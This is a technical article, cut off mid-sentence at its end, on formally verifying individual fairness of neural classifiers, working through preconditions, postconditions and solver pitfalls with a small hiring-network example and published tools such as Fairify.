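# Verifying individual fairness of neural classifiers: preconditions, postconditions and reachability

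## What has to be proved: classifiers, sensitive features and individual fairness

Individual fairness requires that changing a person's sensitive features, such as sex or race, never changes an automated decision about them if everything else about them stays the same. Verifying it means proving mathematically that a program meets this requirement for every possible person, or finding two people who differ only in sensitive features but receive different decisions. The programs considered here are neural classifiers, which are networks of simple arithmetic units that sort inputs into classes such as "hire" and "do not hire".

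Interest in the problem grew out of real cases of bias. Huang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, cite racial bias in COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and gender bias in a recruiting model at Amazon. To guarantee against such bias, researchers usually first define which pairs of people count as comparable (the precondition) and what the two outputs must satisfy (the postcondition). A solver then looks for a comparable pair whose outputs break the postcondition. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) likewise describes individual fairness verification as the question of whether such a pair exists.

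### The classifier as a function

A feed-forward network computes its output in layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed numbers called weights, adds up the results (often with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through an activation function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A neuron is active if its sum is above zero; otherwise it is inactive and contributes nothing to later layers. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022), an early verifier for individual fairness, concentrates on ReLU networks because they are so common in practice.

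After training, a network's weights are fixed and it is an ordinary function, so the same input always produces the same label. To study fairness, it helps to split the input in two. *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) writes the classifier as f(x, s), where x stands for all the non-sensitive features (income, work hours, years of experience) and s for the sensitive ones, which many papers call "protected attributes". Nothing in the weights marks s as sensitive. People decide which features are sensitive on legal or ethical grounds, and *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) treats this choice as specific to the domain and known to the analyst in advance.

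Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, a method for bounding how much of a domain a network treats fairly, illustrate the problem with a hiring network small enough to work through by hand. It has three inputs: the applicant's interview score x1 (1 to 5), sex x2 (0 for female, 1 for male) and years of experience x3 (0 to 5), all whole numbers. There are two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(2x1 + 0.5x2 + 1.2x3)

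h2 = ReLU(−0.2x1 + 0.7x2 + 0.4x3)

o = 0.2·h1 − h2

The label is positive if o exceeds 0 and negative otherwise. In the notation f(x, s), x is the pair (x1, x3) and s is x2, the applicant's sex. Being male adds 0.5 to the sum in h1, which raises the output by 0.1, and adds 0.7 to the sum in h2, which can lower the output by up to 0.7. Experience also has opposing effects, so an extra year sometimes lowers an applicant's output. The network is a teaching example and is not meant as a theory of hiring.

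### From similar people to people who differ in one respect

The modern property descends from a broader one. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, started from the principle that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. Their classifier M is randomised: it assigns each individual a probability distribution over outcomes, in effect a lottery. A function d measures how far apart two individuals are for the task at hand, and a second function D measures how far apart two lotteries are. Fairness is then the condition

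D(M(a), M(b)) ≤ d(a, b) for every two individuals a and b,

which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. One choice for D is total variation distance, which for a yes-or-no decision is simply the difference between the two probabilities of a yes. If two loan applicants are at distance 0.1, their chances of getting the loan may differ by at most ten percentage points.

The fairness condition depends on d. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it, or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They also considered justifying the availability of such a measure one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. This is a serious obstacle to verification, because a prover cannot check a condition that contains an unspecified function.

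Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, avoided the obstacle by comparing only people who differ solely in the sensitive characteristics. Their example is LOAN, an imaginary bank program whose inputs are name, age, race, income, savings, employment status and requested amount. The test runs LOAN on an application, then runs it again with only the race changed. If the decision changes, race caused the change, since everything else stayed fixed, so they call this causal discrimination. The test only checks whether the two decisions agree, so it doesn't require knowing which one was right.

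The survey *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) describes the condition of Dwork and colleagues as a generalisation of causal discrimination. Causal discrimination is the special case in which the classifier is deterministic and d(a, b) is 0 whenever a and b differ only in sensitive features and 1 for all other pairs of distinct people. The total variation distance between two decisions of a deterministic classifier is 0 if they agree and 1 if they do not. The Lipschitz condition therefore always holds for pairs at distance 1, and it holds for pairs at distance 0 exactly when the two labels are equal, which is the requirement of Galhotra and colleagues.

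Under this simplification, two applicants whose incomes differ by one dollar are never compared, however differently the program treats them. The property also does not rule out discrimination through proxies. Any classifier that never reads s satisfies it trivially, so a firm could comply by deleting the sensitive column from its data. Dwork and colleagues call that approach "fairness through blindness" and argue against relying on it, because other features often encode the deleted one. Their standard example is redlining, the denial of financial services to whole neighbourhoods because of who lives there. Galhotra and colleagues describe a case from 2016, in which Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery left out minority neighbourhoods, although race was not among its explicit inputs. A proof of individual fairness in the narrow sense would not have ruled out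 either form of discrimination.

Even so, verification work now usually uses the narrow sense, in which predictions stay the same when only the sensitive attributes change. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives this as the typical formalisation. Group fairness instead compares rates between groups, such as the shares of men and women who get the loan. The rates for two races can be equal even when the program favours one race in some pairs of otherwise identical applicants and the other race in other pairs. This is why Biswas and Rajan describe group fairness as an average-case property and individual fairness as a worst-case one.

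### The definition, global and local

Let X be the set of admissible combinations of non-sensitive features and S the set of admissible combinations of sensitive ones. A classifier f is individually fair on this domain if

for all x in X and all s1, s2 in S: f(x, s1) = f(x, s2).

If s has K possible values, then for each x all K labels must be the same. The label may vary with x, and the formula does not require it to be correct. A classifier that wrongly rejects a candidate still satisfies the formula at that point if it would also reject an otherwise identical candidate of the other sex.

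Individual fairness fails if there are some x and two values s1 and s2 for which the labels differ. Biswas and Rajan define fairness as the absence of any two inputs in the domain that agree on every non-sensitive feature, differ in at least one sensitive feature and get different labels. Two such inputs form a counterexample pair. Other names in the literature for the pair or one of its members include "discriminatory instance", "individual bias instance" and "unfairness witness". A single pair disproves fairness, but a proof of fairness must cover every x in X.

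This is the global version. In the local version, f is fair for one given person (x, s1) if replacing s1 with any other value s2 yields the same label. Checking this takes only K runs of the network, where K is the number of possible values of s. That is enough for a rejected applicant who wants to know whether sex made the difference. Zhang and Sun also count as local any variant that covers a limited region around a given input. Global fairness implies local fairness at every point of the domain, but local fairness at some points does not imply it at the others.

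The difference affects the choice of tools. Most existing verifiers for neural networks address adversarial robustness, the local property that small changes to a given input do not change its label. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) considers methods for that local property insufficient for certifying a global one.

### Thirty pairs of applicants

The hiring network has 5 × 2 × 6 = 60 possible applicants, who form 30 pairs of one woman and one man with the same interview score and experience. In the pair with x1 = 5 and x3 = 5, the woman has h1 = 10 + 6 = 16 and h2 = −1 + 2 = 1, so o = 3.2 − 1 = 2.2. The man has h1 = 16.5 and h2 = 1.7, so o = 3.3 − 1.7 = 1.6. Both labels are positive, so the pair is fair, even though the man's output is lower.

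When x1 = 1 and x3 = 3, the woman has h1 = 2 + 3.6 = 5.6 and h2 = −0.2 + 1.2 = 1, which gives o = 1.12 − 1 = 0.12 and a positive label. The man has h1 = 6.1 and h2 = 1.7, which gives o = 1.22 − 1.7 = −0.48 and a negative label. These two applicants are a counterexample pair, which Kim and colleagues also use. One such pair is enough to show that the hiring network is not individually fair in the global sense.

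The table holds the outputs for all 30 pairs, the woman's first and the man's second. Bold marks the pairs with different labels.

| Interview score x1 | x3 = 0 | x3 = 1 | x3 = 2 | x3 = 3 | x3 = 4 | x3 = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.40 / 0.00** | **0.44 / −0.16** | **0.28 / −0.32** | **0.12 / −0.48** | −0.04 / −0.64 | −0.20 / −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 1.04 / 0.44 | 0.88 / 0.28 | 0.72 / 0.12 | **0.56 / −0.04** | **0.40 / −0.20** |
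| 3 | 1.20 / 1.20 | 1.44 / 1.04 | 1.48 / 0.88 | 1.32 / 0.72 | 1.16 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.60 / 1.70 | 1.84 / 1.64 | 2.08 / 1.48 | 1.92 / 1.32 | 1.76 / 1.16 | 1.60 / 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.00 / 2.10 | 2.24 / 2.24 | 2.48 / 2.08 | 2.52 / 1.92 | 2.36 / 1.76 | 2.20 / 1.60 |

Six pairs violate fairness, at (x1, x3) = (1,0), (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), (2,4) and (2,5). In each pair, the woman gets the positive label and the man gets the negative one. Galhotra and colleagues measure causal discrimination as the share of inputs whose label changes when the sensitive feature changes. Here that share is 12 of 60 applicants, or 20%.

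The pair at (1,0) is a borderline case. The man's output there is exactly 0, and his label is negative only because the rule requires an output strictly above 0. If the rule also accepted 0, both applicants would pass and five violations would remain.

Sex changes the output in 28 of the 30 pairs but the label in only six. Wherever h2 is active for both applicants, the man's output is exactly 0.6 below the woman's, because it gains 0.1 through h1 and loses 0.7 through h2. This drop changes the label only if the woman's output is above 0 and no higher than 0.6. The six violations are therefore all near the decision threshold, at interview scores of 1 and 2. The same network would be individually fair if the firm considered only applicants with a score of 3 or more, so a verdict of "fair" always refers to a particular domain.

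### What testing can and cannot establish

The oldest way to look for such pairs is to test inputs. Themis, a tool by Galhotra and colleagues, draws random inputs, runs each one with the other values of the sensitive characteristics and records how often the output changes. Galhotra and colleagues evaluated it on 20 software instances, 12 of them from earlier research on avoiding discrimination. They found that techniques for removing discrimination often failed, in some cases leaving discrimination against as much as 98% of an input subdomain. Huang and colleagues list several later tools with better search methods, among them AEQUITAS, which follows a global search with a local one, and ADF and EIDIG, which use the network's gradients to find violations. Du and Chen added causal information about which non-sensitive features interact with the sensitive one, and improved on existing test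 generators in 1,209 of 1,296 experimental cases.

A counterexample pair is conclusive, since anyone can rerun the two inputs and compare the labels. A test run that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Ten random draws from the 30 hiring pairs, with repeats allowed, have about an 11% chance (0.8 to the tenth power) of missing all six violations, even though a fifth of the pairs are violations. As Dijkstra argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), program testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. Akash and colleagues apply the same point to discrimination.

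The dictum has an exception, which Dijkstra also discussed, according to the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*. If a function has finitely many possible inputs, testing all of them is a proof. The table above covers every possible input to the hiring network, so if none of its cells were bold, it would prove that the network is fair on its domain.

Whether enumeration is practical depends on the size of the domain, which is the product of the number of values each feature can take. Du and Chen report between 9.2 million and 4.13 × 10^15 possible inputs for the datasets in their experiments. At a million inputs per second, enumerating the smallest domain would take about nine seconds and the largest about 130 years. German Credit, a standard dataset for predicting credit risk, has 20 input features, and Kim and colleagues count over 435 trillion possible individuals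 in its domain. GC-3, one of the networks they examine on this dataset, has only nine hidden neurons, yet running it on every possible individual at the same speed would take almost 14 years. Faster hardware would shorten this considerably, but adding one feature with ten values would multiply the work by ten. If a feature can take any real value in a range, the domain is infinite and enumeration is impossible in principle.

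Random sampling from such a domain can still estimate how common discrimination is. Themis reports a margin of error of z·√(p(1 − p)/r), where r is the number of samples, p is the share of them that showed discrimination and z is a constant for the desired confidence. This formula is misleading in the case that matters most here, when no sample shows discrimination, because p and the margin are then both 0 regardless of the number of samples. A safer rule of thumb is that if r random samples show no discrimination, one can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3/r. For a million samples, that bound is about three in a million, which in the German Credit domain still allows up to about 1.3 billion individuals whose label depends on the sensitive feature.

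A proof over a large domain has to deal with many inputs at once, and the hiring network gives a simple example. Suppose that interview scores and years of experience can be any real numbers, with x1 between 3 and 5 and x3 between 0 and 5. The neuron h1 is always active on this domain, which leaves two cases for h2. If h2 is inactive, o = 0.2·h1, which is positive. If h2 is active, o = 0.6x1 − 0.16x3 for a woman and o = 0.6x1 − 0.16x3 − 0.6 for a man. Both expressions are smallest at x1 = 3 and x3 = 5, where they equal 1.0 and 0.4. The output is therefore positive for everyone, so no counterexample pair exists. This argument covers infinitely many applicants without running the network on any of them.

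## Writing the precondition: which pairs of people are compared

The proof for applicants with interview scores of 3 or more rested on the assumptions that scores and years of experience stayed within fixed ranges, and that the woman and the man in each pair had the same score and years of experience. Anyone who runs a verifier has to write down such assumptions first, as the precondition.

Let the two people be (x, s) and (x′, s′), where x again stands for the non-sensitive features and s for the sensitive ones. If l and u list the lowest and highest admissible value of every feature, the precondition for individual fairness is

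l ≤ (x, s) ≤ u and l ≤ (x′, s′) ≤ u and x = x′ and s ≠ s′,

where s ≠ s′ means that at least one sensitive feature differs. In the hiring example, the 60 applicants form 1,770 possible pairs, and the conditions x = x′ and s ≠ s′ reduce these to the 30 pairs in the table.

An unfair network can pass verification if the precondition leaves out pairs that should be compared, and a fair network can fail if it includes pairs that should not be. Each part of the formula can cause at least one of these errors.

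### Ranges and what lies outside them

Zhang and Sun write that the precondition typically comes from domain knowledge. Biswas and Rajan take the ranges from the training data. They give a range of 1 to 100 for weekly work hours in the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

Taking the ranges from the data is convenient, but the proof then covers only people within those ranges. Suppose that everyone who had ever applied to the hiring firm scored 3 or more. With ranges from the firm's records, the verdict would be "fair". But the proof would not cover the next applicant if he were a man with a score of 2 and four years of experience, whom the network rejects although it would accept a woman with the same record.

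Sensitive features need a range too, and the source of that range can change the result. In *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models*, John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020) built an early verifier for linear classifiers and for kernel classifiers, which label an input by comparing it with stored training examples. They trained some models on masked data, with the sensitive feature set to 0 in every row. All four linear classifiers trained this way passed, but two of the four that used a radial basis function (a common kernel) failed, because a classifier trained on masked data still takes the sensitive feature as an input and can react to values other than 0. If the range had come from the masked data, it would have been 0 to 0, so no two people could have differed in the sensitive feature and every classifier would have passed.

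Ranges can also be too wide. In a small example by Huang and colleagues, the solver flips a label by changing the sensitive feature from 0 to 6. If that feature were sex, coded as 0 or 1, the second input would not correspond to any person. Such mistakes are easier to make when features are rescaled, as they are for many networks, because the precondition has to use the same scale as the network. For example, if work hours from 1 to 100 are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, whole hours become multiples of 1/99.

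### One sensitive feature or all of them

If there is more than one sensitive feature, "different" could mean that at least one differs or that all of them do. The definition by Biswas and Rajan requires a difference in at least one. But the formula they give for the solver has "for all k in P" under the inequality, where P is the set of sensitive features, so it appears to require a difference in every one. The version they published in 2023 has the same subscript.

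The two readings can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose there are two binary sensitive features and, for some fixed x, f(0,0) = f(1,1) = "hire" while f(0,1) = f(1,0) = "reject". With sex and a two-valued race feature, this could be a firm that hires white men and Black women and rejects white women and Black men. If every sensitive feature must differ, the solver compares only (0,0) with (1,1) and (0,1) with (1,0). The labels agree in both pairs, so the network passes, even though changing either feature alone flips the label for all four people. If at least one sensitive feature must differ, the solver compares all six pairs and finds four violations.

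Over a full domain, where every combination of values is admissible, the readings can disagree only if at least two sensitive features are binary. If every sensitive feature has three or more values, then for any s and s′ there is a third combination t that differs from both in every feature, so the "all" reading implies f(x, s) = f(x, t) = f(x, s′). If exactly one feature is binary, a slightly longer chain gives the same result. The problem does not arise in Biswas and Rajan's experiments because they use separate queries for the different sensitive features.

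Such separate queries are enough for a joint guarantee. Kim and colleagues define fairness for one sensitive feature at a time. If changing sex never changes the label at any value of race, and changing race never changes it at any value of sex, then changing both cannot change it either, because the two changes can be made one after the other. This again requires that the intermediate person, with only one feature changed, be admissible.

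Huang and colleagues require the two people to differ in at least one sensitive feature, and encode this as a disjunction: the first sensitive feature differs, or the second does, and so on. For a deterministic classifier, it is simpler still to omit this constraint. This only adds pairs in which both people have the same value for every feature. They are the same input and always get the same label, so they cannot produce a violation.

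### Values between the categories

Sex, race and occupation take a few separate values, whereas a plain range admits every number in between. Consider a network with a single binary input s, the sensitive feature, and the output

y = 0.1 − ReLU(s) + 2·ReLU(s − 0.5),

with a positive label if y exceeds 0. The output is 0.1 at s = 0 and also at s = 1, so the network is fair. At s = 0.5 it is −0.4. A solver that treats s as a real number can pair s = 0 with s = 0.5 and report a violation, and any value from 0.1 to 0.9 would serve equally well as the second input. (The hiring network doesn't have this problem. At any given score and experience, an intermediate value of sex never gets a label that neither 0 nor 1 gets.)

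As John and colleagues point out, allowing fractional values for discrete features only adds pairs, so a proof over the larger set still holds for real people. A counterexample may be spurious, however, and a verifier that keeps rejecting spurious pairs may never finish. As a compromise, they allow fractions for features such as age, which have many ordered values and for which 40.5 is still meaningful. The verifier then checks each combination of values for the discrete features that have only a few. For a sensitive feature with K values, this takes K(K − 1)/2 separate queries, or ten for the five race codes in the Adult data.

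Categories without a natural order, such as race, complicate the precondition further. Developers often use one-hot encoding, which replaces a feature that has k categories with k inputs, of which exactly one is 1 and the rest are 0. With five race categories, only five of the 32 ways to fill the inputs with zeros and ones describe a person. Huang and colleagues therefore require exactly one input to be 1. Requiring the inputs to add up to 1 is not enough if they can be fractions, because a solver could then set two race inputs to 0.5 each.

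The "all must differ" reading also fails with one-hot encoding. With three categories, any two valid codes agree in one position, as (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) do in the third. No pair can then satisfy the precondition, so the solver finds no counterexample for any network, however unfair. Running the solver on the precondition alone first guards against this. If it cannot find a single pair, a later verdict of "fair" gives no information about the network.

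### People who cannot exist

Even when it allows only whole numbers and valid codes, a box of ranges treats the features as independent, though in real data they are not. The Adult data has columns for sex and relationship, and the relationship categories include "husband" and "wife". If sex is the sensitive feature and relationship stays fixed, the solver compares each husband with a woman whose recorded relationship is also "husband".

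One box in Biswas and Rajan's experiments allows every combination of the six relationship codes and the two codes for sex. They report a counterexample pair for it and describe the two people as differing only in race. In the usual column order of the Adult data, the entry that changes is sex, so the pair does not meet the precondition of the query they describe. If the codes follow alphabetical order, as they do with a widely used encoding tool, one of the two people is a female husband, and both people have a bachelor's degree in one education column and a master's in the other.

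Impossible combinations can be excluded with extra linear constraints based on domain knowledge, which John and colleagues note their method can take, although they report no experiments with them. But if a husband must be male, then no husband has a counterpart of the other sex, and the solver never checks how the network treats husbands. A classifier that approves husbands and rejects everyone else would therefore pass with the exclusion. It would also pass with the plain box, because it ignores the sex column. The solver can detect the problem only if the precondition matches husbands with wives, in effect treating both as "spouse". The data cannot determine whether husbands and wives are comparable, so whoever writes the precondition has to decide.

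A precondition that excludes impossible people should still include rare ones. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that, in the Adult data, men who work more than 40 hours a week outnumber women who do so by about seven to one. Women who work long hours are unusual in this dataset, but they do exist, and excluding them would remove a comparison that matters.

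The German Credit dataset records sex and marital status as one combined code. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), one of the codes covers both single men and women who are married, separated or divorced, and 31% of the people in the data have it. It is impossible to tell a person's sex from this code, yet fairness researchers, including Biswas and Rajan and Huang and colleagues, continue to use "sex" as a feature of this dataset. A verifier can still prove something true about the input named "sex", but that input does not reliably record anyone's sex.

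John and colleagues instead treat the combined feature as sensitive. A proof that changing its code never changes the label also shows that neither sex nor marital status can affect the label through that feature. A counterexample is ambiguous, because the two codes may differ in marital status, in sex or in both.

### Questions about part of the population

Biswas and Rajan define targeted fairness, in which the analyst adds constraints that limit the query to a chosen group. In their example, a developer wants to know whether a network is fair in giving loans to people who have at least a high-school education, work more than 50 hours a week and have a job in sales. The solver uses these tighter ranges in place of the original ones, and the rest of the precondition stays the same.

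For the hiring network, one such target is applicants with a score of at least 2 and at most three years of experience. It contains 16 of the 30 pairs, and none of them violates fairness, so the network is fair for this group. A firm could run a series of such queries to find where its network is unfair. John and colleagues also suggest this use, tightening the ranges step by step to find regions where a model is fair.

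How easily a target can be stated depends on how the feature is coded. "At least high school" is a simple range if education is a number that rises with the level of schooling. If the codes are assigned alphabetically, "10th grade" comes first and "some college" last, so the same group is scattered across the scale and must be specified as a list of values. A target that admits only women leaves no pairs that differ in sex, so a query comparing people by sex passes automatically.

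A developer who knows where the violations are can also abuse targeting by choosing a target that excludes them. The result would be correct, but it would be little evidence that the network is fair to the people it is actually used on.

### Similar people instead of identical ones

The strict precondition never compares someone aged 40 with someone aged 41. To loosen it, John and colleagues divide the features into groups and give each group a threshold, the largest difference that still counts as insignificant. The strict version is the case where the threshold is infinite for the sensitive features, which allows any difference, and zero for the rest, which requires equality. They used this version in their experiments.

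In one counterexample, a linear classifier for the Adult data predicts a high income for a married white professional of 60 who has a bachelor's degree and works eight hours a week, but a low income if only the race changes to "other". On the German Credit data, the verifier found violations in two of six classifiers. Random testing with the Themis algorithm, using 50,000 samples, found none in any of them.

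Biswas and Rajan carried the idea over to neural networks under the name ε-fairness. A network is ε-fair if no two people in the domain satisfy all of the following:

|x_i − x′_i| ≤ ε_i for every non-sensitive feature i,

s_j ≠ s′_j for at least one sensitive feature j,

f(x, s) ≠ f(x′, s′).

If the tolerance for age is five years, a 40-year-old man and a 44-year-old woman who are otherwise alike must get the same label. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* also uses a separate tolerance for each non-sensitive feature. People whose non-sensitive features match exactly are within any tolerance, so every ε-fair network is also fair in the strict sense, but not every network that is fair in the strict sense is ε-fair.

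If the precondition for the hiring network lets experience differ by up to one year while the score stays equal, the number of pairs grows from 30 to 80 and the number of violations from 6 to 16. In one of the new violations, a woman with a score of 2 and three years of experience has an output of 0.72 and gets the positive label, while a man with the same score and four years of experience has an output of −0.04 and gets the negative label. The strict version does not compare these two people, even though the man has more experience.

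A tolerance makes sense only for a feature with a meaningful scale. If an analyst numbers occupations from 0 to 9, a tolerance of 1 makes occupation 3 similar to occupation 4 only because of the numbering. For such features, it is sensible either to require equal values or to let the values differ freely. Biswas and Rajan let marital status differ freely in a query about race, which in effect treats it as a second sensitive feature.

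Even small tolerances can have large effects, because a chain of similar people can connect two who are very different. The definition also permits every feature to differ by its full tolerance at once, so two applicants could count as similar despite being five years apart in age, five hours apart in weekly work and one level apart in education.

### Learned measures of similarity

A distance function can limit the total difference between two people. Benussi, Patane and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks*, returned to the idea of Dwork and colleagues that a metric should define similarity. Their precondition is d(a, b) ≤ ε for two complete inputs a and b, and their output condition limits how far the two scores may differ. The simplest metric they consider is a weighted one,

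d(a, b) = (Σ θ_i |a_i − b_i|^p)^(1/p),

in which sensitive features have weight θ_i = 0 and can therefore differ freely. Take p = 1 and ε = 1 in the hiring network, with weight 1 for score and for experience. Two applicants may then differ by one point or by one year but not by both.

The Mahalanobis distance goes further and takes account of how features vary together. It is

d(a, b) = √((a − b)ᵀ S (a − b)),

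where S is a matrix with a number for each pair of features. Benussi and colleagues learn S from data. They first train a simple model to predict the sensitive feature from the non-sensitive ones. The weights of this model point in the directions along which the non-sensitive features reveal, say, a person's sex. They then choose S so that movement along these directions adds nothing to the distance.

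Suppose, for example, that there are two non-sensitive features in standardised units, and that the direction which predicts sex is (0.6, 0.8). The construction gives

S = [0.64, −0.48; −0.48, 0.36].

The metric ignores differences along this direction, which predicts sex. Two people who differ by (3, 4), exactly along it, are therefore at distance 0, while two who differ by (4, −3), at right angles to it, are at distance 5. Both differences have Euclidean length 5.

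The learned metric helps address the problem of proxies. In their certification experiments, Benussi and colleagues removed the sensitive features before training. Such a network passes trivially under the strict precondition, because the people in each pair then have identical inputs. The learned metric also pairs people whose remaining features differ, so a network that relies on a proxy for sex can still fail.

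The drawback is that a feature can predict sex and also be a legitimate qualification. If the women in a dataset have had shorter careers, experience helps to predict sex, and the metric discounts differences in experience. In the extreme case, it places a beginner and a veteran at distance 0, and only the ranges limit how much their experience can differ. Whether an employer may reward experience in such a case is a legal and ethical question, and training a model to predict sex cannot settle it. The precondition also depends on a sample, so two auditors with different data could learn different matrices and reach different verdicts on the same network.

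The Mahalanobis condition is also harder to give to a solver than a set of ranges, because it is quadratic. Benussi and colleagues replace it with a looser linear one. They rotate the coordinates so that S becomes diagonal, with entries Λ_i, and limit the difference in each new coordinate to ε/√Λ_i. The result is a box that encloses the original ellipsoid. With k non-zero entries, the corners of the box lie at distance ε√k, which for k = 36 is six times the permitted distance. As with fractional values, the extra pairs do not invalidate a proof, but anyone who gets a counterexample should check it against the original distance.

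## Writing the postcondition: what equal treatment means at the output

For individual fairness, the basic postcondition is that both people in a pair get the same label, f(x, s) = f(x′, s′). The solver receives the negation, f(x, s) ≠ f(x′, s′), together with the precondition.

### From labels to raw outputs

The last layer of a network computes a number, the raw output y, and not a label. Many two-class networks pass y through the sigmoid function,

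Sig(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)),

which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Developers usually read this value as a probability, and the program chooses the positive label if it exceeds 0.5. The exponential is awkward for verification, because many solvers handle only linear expressions and functions made of linear pieces, such as ReLU.

Biswas and Rajan remove the sigmoid by computing a weakest precondition, a concept Dijkstra introduced in the 1970s for reasoning about programs. It is the least restrictive condition that must hold before a step to guarantee that a given condition holds after it. Suppose a step adds 1 to z, and z should exceed 3 afterwards. The weakest precondition is z > 2. Requiring z > 5 would also be enough, but it is stricter than necessary.

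The sigmoid is strictly increasing and Sig(0) = 0.5, so Sig(y) exceeds 0.5 exactly when y exceeds 0. The labels of two people therefore differ exactly when one of the raw outputs y and y′ is above 0 and the other is not. Checking the raw outputs involves no approximation, and the solver does not have to handle an exponential.

A postcondition on the value before the sigmoid should compare labels, not probabilities. Biswas and Rajan start from the condition Sig(y) ≠ Sig(y′), which, taken literally, holds whenever y ≠ y′. In the hiring network, it would flag 28 of the 30 pairs, although only six get different labels. Their final condition compares signs, as intended, but has a gap at zero.

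### An output of exactly zero

Their condition for a violation is

(y < 0 and y′ > 0) or (y > 0 and y′ < 0).

The outputs in the borderline hiring pair at (x1, x3) = (1,0) are 0.4 and exactly 0. The labels differ, but neither half of the condition holds, so the solver cannot find this pair. Over the full domain, the verdict is still "unfair" because of the other five violations. But if the firm asked only about applicants with no experience, the solver would return UNSAT, because the pair at (1,0) is the only violation among that group's five pairs. The firm would then have a false proof of fairness for a group in which sex decides one of the outcomes.

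The corrected condition is

(y > 0 and y′ ≤ 0) or (y ≤ 0 and y′ > 0).

The condition has to match the rule the deployed program applies, so if the program also gives the positive label at 0, the condition should use y ≥ 0 and y′ < 0, or the reverse.

Exact zeros can matter because a ReLU network can produce them over whole regions of its domain. If every neuron in the last hidden layer is inactive, the raw output equals the bias of the output neuron, or 0 if that neuron has no bias.

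Some tools cannot express the corrected condition exactly. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) builds on the network verifier Marabou, which accepts linear constraints with ≤, ≥ and = but not strict inequalities. A safe substitute is y ≥ 0 and y′ ≤ 0, or the reverse. It only adds pairs in which at least one output is exactly 0, so a proof remains valid, and running the network on a reported pair shows whether it is a false alarm.

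### Softmax and more than two classes

Other networks have one raw output for each class and apply the softmax function, which divides e^(y_i) by the sum of the exponentials of all the outputs. With two classes, the probability of class 1 is Sig(y1 − y0), so the solver only needs the sign of y1 − y0. Biswas and Rajan express a violation as two implications:

(if y0 > y1 then y0′ < y1′) and (if y0 < y1 then y0′ > y1′).

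If the first person's outputs are tied, both implications hold automatically because neither "if" applies. The solver can then report a violation whatever the second person's outputs are, even if both people get the same label. It does not miss any real violation, because if a tied person and an untied one get different labels, the solver can put the tied person first. The error at zero in the sigmoid condition is more serious, since it can lead to a certificate for an unfair network. If ties go to class 0, the exact condition is y1 > y0 and y1′ ≤ y0′, or y1 ≤ y0 and y1′ > y0′.

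With more than two classes, the label is still the class with the largest raw output, because softmax preserves the order of the outputs, but a single comparison of signs is no longer enough. The labels differ if some class i has the largest output for the first person while another class k has a larger output than i for the second. With n classes there are n(n − 1) such pairs of i and k, or 20 for five classes. Athavale and colleagues run a separate query for each class i, because Marabou cannot express the position of the largest output.

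The postcondition also needs a rule for ties. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which studies networks built from logic gates instead of ordinary neurons, includes one in its condition. A class wins if it scores at least as high as every class before it in the list and strictly higher than every class after it.

### Why similar people cannot all get the same label

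Many useful classifiers can meet the requirement of equal labels under the strict precondition. But ε-fairness also compares people whose non-sensitive features differ slightly. If every non-sensitive feature has a tolerance above zero (at least one step for features that take whole numbers), only a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same label, passes.

To prove this, take any two people (a, s) and (b, t) in the box of admissible inputs. Move from a to b in small steps, none of which changes any feature by more than its tolerance. The intermediate points all lie in the box because each feature stays between its values in a and b. Neighbours in this chain must also differ in a sensitive feature, so let the sensitive values alternate between s and t, or between s and any other value if s and t are equal. If the chain reaches b with the wrong sensitive value, add one step that changes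 only that value. Every pair of neighbours now meets the precondition and must have the same label, so the first and last person do too. Since these could be any two people, everyone has the same label.

In the hiring network, with tolerances of one point and one year, one such chain runs from a woman with a score of 1 and five years of experience to a man with a score of 5 and none:

| Applicant | Score | Experience | Output |
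|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1 | 5 | −0.20 |
| Man | 2 | 4 | −0.04 |
| Woman | 3 | 3 | 1.32 |
| Man | 4 | 2 | 1.48 |
| Woman | 5 | 1 | 2.24 |
| Man | 5 | 0 | 2.10 |

The network rejects the first applicant and accepts the last, so the label must change somewhere between them, in this case between the second and third applicants.

The problem has little to do with discrimination, because a firm that accepts everyone with a score of 3 or more and never looks at sex also fails. A woman with a score of 3 and a man with a score of 2 are similar but get different labels. Athavale and colleagues note that only "degenerate" networks, which give every input the same label, could pass.

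If only some features have a tolerance, a chain cannot change the others, and a fair classifier may still depend on those other features. In their relaxed queries, Biswas and Rajan loosened one non-sensitive feature at a time. A network passes such a query over the whole domain only if its label does not depend on the loosened feature at all. For two sets of relaxed queries, they reached verdicts on 21 and 22 of their 25 networks, all of them violations, although most of these networks also fail the strict version.

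Comparing similar people therefore requires a weaker postcondition. Researchers have either allowed the outputs to differ slightly or exempted people whom the network classifies with low confidence.

### Bounding the difference in scores

Benussi and colleagues use a form of the property that they take from John and colleagues. For every two people a and b,

if d(a, b) ≤ ε, then |f(a) − f(b)| ≤ δ,

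where f now stands for the probability and not the label. Over a chain of N steps, the probability may drift by up to Nδ, so the label can change gradually. They do not test one value of δ but compute the largest difference between any two similar people,

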